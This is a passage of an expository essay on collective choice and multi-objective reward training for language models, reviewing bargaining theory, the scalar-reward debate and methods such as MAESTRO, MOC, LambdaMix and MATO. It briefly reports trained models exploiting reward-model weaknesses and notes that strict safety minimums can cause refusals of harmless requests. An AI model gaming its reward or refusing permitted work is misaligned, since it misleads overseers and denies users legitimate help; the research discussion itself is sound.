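Disagreement about probabilities can also make a planner who uses expected utility reject a bet that everyone wants. Suppose the planner weights Alice and Bob equally and gives red a probability of q. An even split is worth 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.414, while giving the whole cake to the better predictor is worth q + (1 − q) = 1. The planner must therefore choose the even split whatever q is, although Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. Mongin proved more generally in 1995 that, under some technical conditions, a planner who uses expected utility and respects every unanimous preference either must copy one person's probabilities or utility function or can't exist. Desai and colleagues' agent avoids this problem because it doesn't apply a single set of probabilities to everyone's utility.

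Letting the planner leave some options unranked does not remove the problem. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) considers people who find many probabilities plausible, some more than others. If each person cares about something that leaves the others indifferent, a planner who respects unanimity must ignore someone unless they all share a most plausible belief. For example, if Alice thinks the most plausible probability of red is 0.51 and Bob thinks it is 0.49, the planner must ignore one of them, even if both find anything from 0.4 to 0.6 fairly plausible.

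Respecting unanimity only when people agree on both probabilities and utilities avoids the impossibility, but Mongin shows that it commits a planner who uses expected utility to accepting any shared judgement about which of two events is more likely. That can be a mistake. Suppose two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn of 95% black and 5% white balls, then put it back. An observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is two, an even number. In this example, the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers and reconsider.

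*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) instead proposes principles that apply only where people's tastes do not conflict. Alice and Bob each want the cake, so their tastes conflict, and a planner could ignore their shared preference for the bet. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test might also be too narrow for people who have no precise probabilities.

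Whether the objection rules out changing weights depends on their purpose. Two parties who must both agree before anything gets built may accept changing weights when they would refuse fixed ones, and neither has to admit to being wrong. But a planner who wants to make people better off can't count their optimism as a benefit. In the cake example, the promised gain comes entirely from the disagreement. If we use the same probability for both people, whatever it is, their total expected utility falls from 1.414 to 1.104.

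### Fairness and bargaining

An option can be Pareto-optimal and still be very unfair. If Alice gets the whole cake, nobody can give Bob a slice without taking it from her, so the division is Pareto-optimal. Every other division that wastes nothing is also Pareto-optimal.

A group can rule out more options if it is willing to compare its members' utilities. Rădulescu and colleagues describe Lorenz optimality, which also removes an option if another has at least as high a total utility and spreads it more fairly. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are on the same scale, an even split has the highest total and the most equal distribution, so it is the only division of the cake left.

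John Nash proposed a solution that doesn't require a common scale in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It starts from the disagreement point, the utilities d₁ and d₂ that two people would get if they failed to reach a deal. Nash required the chosen point to meet four conditions:

1. No other available point is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
2. If the two people's positions are identical, they get the same utility.
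3. Changing the scale of either person's utility does not change the deal.
4. Removing options that were not chosen does not change the deal.

If the two can also use lotteries, so that the set of available points is convex, only one rule meets all four. It selects the point that maximises the product of their gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

If Alice and Bob both get nothing without a deal, the product of their utilities is largest when they split the cake equally. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so an equal split is still best. After that change, a robot that maximised the sum of their utilities would give Alice 99% of the cake.

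The solution does depend on what happens if talks fail. Suppose Alice would then keep a quarter of the cake and the rest would go to waste. Her disagreement utility is 0.5 and Bob's is still 0, so the product is now largest when Alice gets 71% and Bob gets 29%. This may be a realistic prediction of a deal, but it is fair only if Alice has a right to her stronger position. The fourth condition is also questionable. If both start from nothing and a new rule limits Alice to 60% of the cake, the Nash solution is still an even split, even though the rule worsens her best possible result but not Bob's.

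The Nash solution also gives weights for a weighted sum. At the chosen point, each person's weight is proportional to 1 divided by their gain. In the example where Alice would keep a quarter, she gains 0.34 and Bob gains 0.54, so her weight is about 1.6 times his. Bargaining can therefore provide the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves unspecified, but these weights reflect each person's power to refuse.

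The Nash solution does not deal with spurious unanimity. If Alice and Bob bargain before seeing the cake, each using their own probabilities and each getting nothing if they fail to agree, the Nash solution is the rule that gives each an expected 0.906. That rule fails the no-betting test.

It also doesn't make people honest. Suppose Alice and Bob bargain over the cake itself, and Alice pretends that her utility equals her share rather than its square root, which makes her seem less averse to risk. The solution then gives her two-thirds of the cake instead of half. Rădulescu and colleagues point to mechanism design, which uses payments to ensure that nobody gains by lying. But this generally requires people to state their preferences exactly and software to find optimal or near-optimal plans, which may be impossible when the problem is large or people can't say precisely what they want.

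## AI systems trained on several goals

A company that trains a chatbot wants it to be helpful without being harmful, and its users would not all balance these two goals the same way. The usual training method still combines the goals and the users' preferences into a single reward number, and researchers disagree about what this loses.

### The dispute over one reward number

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that one numerical signal can express every goal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) make the separate claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising such a signal in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that only tries to stay full has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. Another of their main examples is AlphaZero, a program that received a reward of 1 for winning a game of Go, −1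 for losing and 0 for every earlier move. It learned to balance attack against defence without a separate reward for doing so.

"Reward is enough" treats problems with several goals as a special case, because a scalar reward (a single number) can represent a weighted combination of goals. It also suggests that intelligence may depend little on which reward is chosen. An agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

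Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) had already argued in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that ethical, legal and safety frameworks for AI all involve factors that may conflict, and that maximising a single expected utility handles decisions involving such factors poorly. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied directly to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They treat a scalar reward as the special case in which the list of rewards has one entry.

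They argue that reducing a longer list to one number loses information. Maximising a weighted sum never selects an unsupported option such as the council's plan C. No single number can represent a lexicographic order, in which any gain on the first goal outweighs every gain on the second. A system trained on fixed weights is also hard to adapt. A self-driving car trained on one weighting of speed, comfort, safety and fuel use needs retraining if fuel prices rise. Finally, the engineers who choose the weights, like the one who tuned the reservoir's reward, may not be responsible for the results, and the people who are responsible can't see that choice in a single number.

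Vamplew and colleagues also point to animals, which have separate drives for hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. The brain may compare these on something like a common scale, but their weights change, so food counts for more when the animal is hungry. This is weak evidence against a scalar reward, because Silver and colleagues count the agent's body as part of its environment, which lets one fixed reward rule depend on how hungry the animal is.

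### What a scalar reward can express

A little algebra settles part of the dispute. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, and its only goal is to make the same choice both times. If each step's reward depends only on that step's choice, then

[r₁(L) + r₂(L)] + [r₁(R) + r₂(R)] = [r₁(L) + r₂(R)] + [r₁(R) + r₂(L)]

The rewards of the two good policies add up to the same total as those of the two bad ones, so the good policies can't both get a higher reward than either bad one. Recording the first choice in the state solves this problem, because the second step can then give a reward of 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise.

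The same method works for any utility function u of the final scores, at least when the task ends after a fixed number of steps. If the state includes the running totals, the agent can receive u(G) at the end, where G is the vector of totals. A single reward can therefore make plan C the best choice, but the agent receives it only once, which slows learning further.

Memory doesn't help when the agent cares about the utility of its average outcome. Suppose one policy always scores (10, 0), another always scores (0, 10), and utility is the smaller of the two average scores. Each policy has a utility of 0, while tossing a coin to choose between them has a utility of 5. But under any scalar reward, the coin toss's expected reward is the average of the two policies' expected rewards, so it can't rank above both.

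A scalar reward can represent a lexicographic order in some cases but not others. If scores on the first goal are whole numbers and scores on the second range from 0 to 100, giving the first goal 101 times the weight of the second reproduces the order. If the agent can choose among lotteries, no weight is large enough, because the expected scores of two lotteries on the first goal can differ by an arbitrarily small amount. A scalar reward also ranks every pair of options, so it can't represent incomplete preferences.

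Vamplew and colleagues' point about missed trade-offs therefore holds only in part. It applies to weighted sums, and to every scalar reward when the agent cares about averages in a non-linear way. But an engineer who knows that the council wants plan C can still write a reward that selects it. The points about changing priorities and hidden value judgements are unaffected, because knowing that a suitable reward exists is little help to someone who doesn't yet know the priorities or has no authority to set them. These are objections to a way of building AI systems, and Vamplew and colleagues accept that practical difficulties do not refute the theoretical hypothesis.

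Preference-conditioned policies are a compromise in which the agent reads a weight for each goal as part of its input. Each training reward can still be a single number, the sum of the goals' scores multiplied by those weights, but this requires a separate score for each goal. Many adjustable language models work this way.

### A reward model for each goal

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. It learns from pairs of answers to the same request, where a person has marked one as better. Training maximises the average of

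log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, there is a 73% chance that a person would prefer it. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that this normally commits every user to one average preference chosen by the developer.

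Keeping the goals separate requires a reward model or other score for each one, and those scores can be wrong. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measure humour with a classifier that favours brief, casual replies over long explanations, while their helpfulness goal requires thorough detail. Some of the conflict they measure between humour and helpfulness may therefore be about length. Splitting a reward into parts makes such errors easier to find, but it also adds more flawed scores that a model can learn to exploit.

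The simplest way to offer a choice of trade-offs between goals is to train one model for each weighting. Lee and colleagues used 102 hours of computing on a graphics processor (GPU) to do this for a model with 7 billion parameters and 11 weightings. Three other approaches need less computing: training one model that takes the weighting as input, merging models trained on separate goals, and mixing outputs during text generation.

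### Training one model that reads the weights

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, puts the goals' weights at the start of the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Designers have to decide which weights to train such a model on, and the best choice differs between tasks. When Lee and colleagues tried three fixed distributions of weights, the one concentrated near equal weights worked best when the goals were harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst when they were humour and helpfulness.

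MAESTRO therefore lets an adversary, a second learning rule, pick the distribution. The training problem is

max over models, min over α, of E[w · J(w)]

Here J(w) is the model's vector of average scores when it reads weights w, and α sets the distribution from which the program draws w. This is a Dirichlet distribution, with one positive number αᵢ for each goal. With two goals and α = (1, 1), every weighting is equally likely. Each round of training has four steps:

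1. The program draws weights for eight prompts, and the model answers them. The program compares the answers on each goal, turns the comparisons into scores between 0 and 1, and takes the weighted sums.
2. The adversary shifts the distribution towards weights with low sums.
3. The program draws weights from the new distribution, and the model answers 64 more prompts.
4. Reinforcement learning makes answers more likely if their weighted reward was higher than expected.

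In the second step, the adversary multiplies each αᵢ by exp(−ηgᵢ), where gᵢ estimates how much a higher αᵢ would raise the average weighted sum. Suppose α is (1, 1), η is 0.1 and the estimates are 0.5 and −0.5. The new values are 0.951 and 1.051, so the average weight on the first goal falls from 50% to 47.5%.

A low sum may reflect the weights rather than a need for more practice. The council's best possible utility is 10 when only one goal counts but 6.8 when speed has a weight of 0.4. An adversary that seeks low scores would keep choosing a weight of 0.4 even if the model already did as well there as possible. The shortfall from the best achievable score would be a better guide, but nobody knows that score before training.

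Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, a fairly old model, and compared MAESTRO with several alternatives. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups merge separately trained models. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) puts target scores in the prompt and trains the model on examples labelled with their scores. Panacea builds the weights into the network's added parameters and practises on a fixed distribution. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a set of risky requests, the averages over five runs were:

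| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Score at the worst-served weights | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO's largest relative gain was at the worst-served weights, where its adversary is meant to improve results. On summarising Reddit posts briefly but faithfully, its hypervolume (1.48) was about the same as that of Bone Soups (1.47), and it came third on average weighted score. Brevity and faithfulness barely conflicted on this task, so there were few poorly served weights for the adversary to find.

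Lee and colleagues also rescored the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while RiC's scores fell sharply, which suggests that RiC had learned the quirks of the reward models it was trained with. This check is useful, though the new reward models may make some of the same mistakes as the old ones.

He and colleagues' method, MOC, also trains one model that reads the weights, but adds a penalty when its average scores differ too much from the weights themselves:

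c₁ × (weighted objective) − c₂ × max(MSE(average scores, weights) − φ, 0)

MSE is the mean squared error, φ is the permitted error, and the program recalculates c₁ and c₂ during training to balance the two terms. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a single GPU with 11 weightings. On humour and helpfulness, MOC reached a hypervolume of 14.18, compared with 6.77 for separate models, 6.69 for RiC and 6.10 for Rewarded Soups. On harmlessness and helpfulness, its lead was smaller, at 10.22 to RiC's 9.26. Answers from both MOC and the separate models followed the order of the requested weights perfectly, but He and colleagues trained the separate models for only five weightings.

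The penalty alone can favour a dominated result. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), average scores of (1, 1) have an error of 0.25, while scores of (2, 2), which are better on both goals, have an error of 2.25. He and colleagues say that higher rewards are not always better when the aim is control, but a user who asks for equal weights is unlikely to object to higher scores on both goals.

### Merging separately trained models

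Rewarded Soups starts with several copies of one model and trains each on a different goal. When a user supplies weights, the program averages the copies parameter by parameter:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two copies. The user can try any weights without more training, but the blend itself has not been trained. Because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, averaging the copies' parameters may not average their outputs. For example, if a network multiplies two parameters, copies with parameters (2, 0) and (0, 2) both output 0, but their average, (1, 1), outputs 1. Merging still often works when the copies share a starting point, but this has to be tested for each task.

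In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) train the blends directly. Their method, LambdaMix, freezes the original model and gives each goal an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. In each round, it picks weights, mixes the adapters in those proportions and has the mixed model write a group of answers. It scores every answer on every goal and rescales each goal's scores to have the same spread within the group. It then combines the rescaled scores using the same weights and updates the adapters to favour the better answers. Training starts with equal weights and gradually moves towards more extreme ones.

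The researchers tested four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On helpfulness and harmlessness with Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.874, compared with 0.776 for the best rival, a model that reads the weights in its prompt. Changing the weights moved LambdaMix's average helpfulness by 1.93 points and the rival's by 0.30. When the researchers varied only the adapter mixture or only the reward weights during training, LambdaMix's average helpfulness moved by less than 0.14 points. The model apparently learns to respond to the weights only if they affect both what it writes and what earns a reward.

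On Olmo 3 7B, a method called HoE, which trains several adapters and a router to choose among them, had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on this task. It also did better on mathematics problems with extra formatting instructions, by 0.558 to 0.529. HoE used three times as many training answers as LambdaMix.

### Mixing outputs at run time

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for each possible next token. Multi-objective decoding (MOD) trains a model for each goal and mixes the models' probabilities in the proportions the user chooses. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) avoids training by using one model with different instructions.

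For each token, MATO runs the model with no preference instruction, with an instruction for each goal alone, and with all the goals together. It calculates a reward for each goal from the first two kinds of run:

reward for goal k = β log [ P(token | instruction k) / P(token | no instruction) ]

If an instruction to be concise raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the token earns 0.69β for conciseness. MATO adds up these rewards over the answer so far, calls the total Rₖ, and gives more weight to goals that have fallen behind:

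new weight of goal k ∝ original weight × exp(−Rₖ/τ)

If the original weights are equal, τ = 1 and the totals are 1 and 0, the new weights are 0.27 and 0.73. MATO raises each goal's token probabilities to the power of its new weight, then multiplies them all together with the probabilities from the run with all the goals. It then strengthens the combined effect of the instructions in up to 80 small adjustments, with penalties that keep the result stable, and picks a token.

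Luo and colleagues gave 945 requests four preferences each, drawn from a list of 107. GPT-4o rated how well the answers met each preference, from 1 to 5. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Method | Answers scoring at least 3 on all four preferences | Average score | Average of each answer's lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 43% | 3.66 | 2.34 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 70% | 4.19 | 3.23 |
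| OPAD, an earlier run-time method | 74% | 4.28 | 3.39 |
| MATO | 75% | 4.30 | 3.42 |

Simply stating the preferences produced most of the improvement. MATO's lead over OPAD was larger on Llama-3.1-8B, at 73% to 68%. MATO needs no training but takes about 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a single trained model.

Another experiment varied the balance between helpfulness and humour. RiC, MOD and training separate models all produced smooth, evenly spread fronts, but generally scored lower overall than the methods that needed no training. Prompting alone scored well but responded unevenly to the weights. How well a model scores and how smoothly it responds to the weights are separate qualities. A model that moves smoothly through (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) is easy to adjust, but one that always scores (4, 4) is better whatever the weights. Hypervolume combines both qualities in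 one figure, so it doesn't show which one a model lacks.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the trained models did worse because the test requests differed from the training ones. They also found trained models giving answers that meant little but exploited weaknesses in the reward models. It is still surprising that these models did worse on the scores they were trained to maximise, so weak training runs may partly explain the result. The value of prompting also depends on the model. In Lee and colleagues' tests, prompting barely changed LLaMA-2-7B's answers, while training widened the range four to five times.

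### Safety as a goal or a constraint

If harmlessness is one of the adjustable goals, a user can turn it down. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge this and recommend that developers test the available settings and restrict them where necessary. With MAESTRO, anyone who writes the prompt can set the weights. In one example, Lee and colleagues attach weights to a question about making a bomb, and the people an answer could hurt have no say in those weights.

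Requiring a minimum weight on harmlessness does not guarantee a minimum harmlessness score. Karouzos and Aletras show three answers from LambdaMix to a question about manipulative marketing. The answer scored 10.6 for harmlessness with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with half the weight, and 7.8 with none. A rule requiring at least half the weight would have allowed the lowest-scoring answer. These are single answers, and average harmlessness on that model never fell as its weight rose, but one harmful answer can hurt someone.

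The alternative is to make safety a constraint:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to harmlessness ≥ c

Setting a minimum safety score stops users from trading safety away, but the developer must decide whether the minimum applies to the average or to each answer. If it applies to the average, 99 answers scoring 10 and one scoring −50 would pass a minimum of 9. A minimum for each answer is stricter, but it can make the model refuse harmless requests when the reward model misjudges them. Constraints also don't rank the options when none of them meets the constraints. For example, a self-driving car that can no longer avoid a collision has to compare harms to choose the least harmful one.

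A third approach is to design the reward so that ethical behaviour is always optimal. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists compliance with moral norms among the uses of multi-objective learning and cites work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who do this. The designer scores the task and ethical behaviour separately, finds the coverage set for weighted sums, and calculates how heavily to weight ethics so that the most ethical policy is optimal. Suppose three policies score (10, 4), (8, 8) and (5, 10), where the second number is the ethics score. If the reward is the task score plus k times the ethics score, the most ethical policy is best whenever k is above 1.5. With k = 2, the totals are 18, 24 and 25, so an ordinary learning agent that maximises this single reward will choose the most ethical policy.

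Both sides of the scalar reward dispute can cite this design as support, since the agent needs only one number but the designer needs the separate scores to find that number. The design's guarantee covers only the policies in the designer's model. If the agent discovered a policy worth (30, 9), that policy would score highest at k = 2, and the designer would have needed k above 25 to prevent this. The guarantee also depends on the ethics score being right, so the design suits small, well-understood environments better than a chatbot that people can ask anything.

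### Who sets the weights

Vamplew and colleagues want the people responsible for a system to choose its trade-offs, and the system to explain the available options. Adjustable models make this possible but don't determine whose choice should count. Users can reasonably decide how funny their own answers should be, but harmlessness also concerns other people. Under Harsanyi's theorem, a developer who instead combines everyone's preferences should use a weighted sum, but the theorem doesn't provide the weights.

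Even a person with the authority to choose the weights may not know what they mean. Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2 and harmlessness scores have one of 0.5. LambdaMix rescales both to the same spread, so a request for equal weights puts 20% on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness in terms of the original scores. Without rescaling, the same request would produce a different model. Rescaling improved hypervolume on all four models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but reduced it on two of the four for mathematics with formatting instructions, so neither choice of units is clearly right.

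He and colleagues suggest that another program could translate ordinary instructions into weights. This would be easier to use, but the program's weights would then determine how many points of harmlessness to give up when a user asks for answers that are "a bit more direct". A developer could reduce the risk of a tradeoff the user doesn't want by showing sample answers at several settings, following the older practice of presenting real alternatives before asking for weights.

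Some trade-offs will arise that nobody considered in advance. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against workers' safety, damaged goods and lost production. They propose that the system estimate how uncertain it is about the trade-off people would want, then ask a responsible person or shut down safely. As Wang's argument implies, a Pareto set alone can't provide that estimate, so the system also needs information about people's preferences. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, there may be no time to ask or to shut down. The system then has to act on the weights it has and report what it did so the people responsible can review it.
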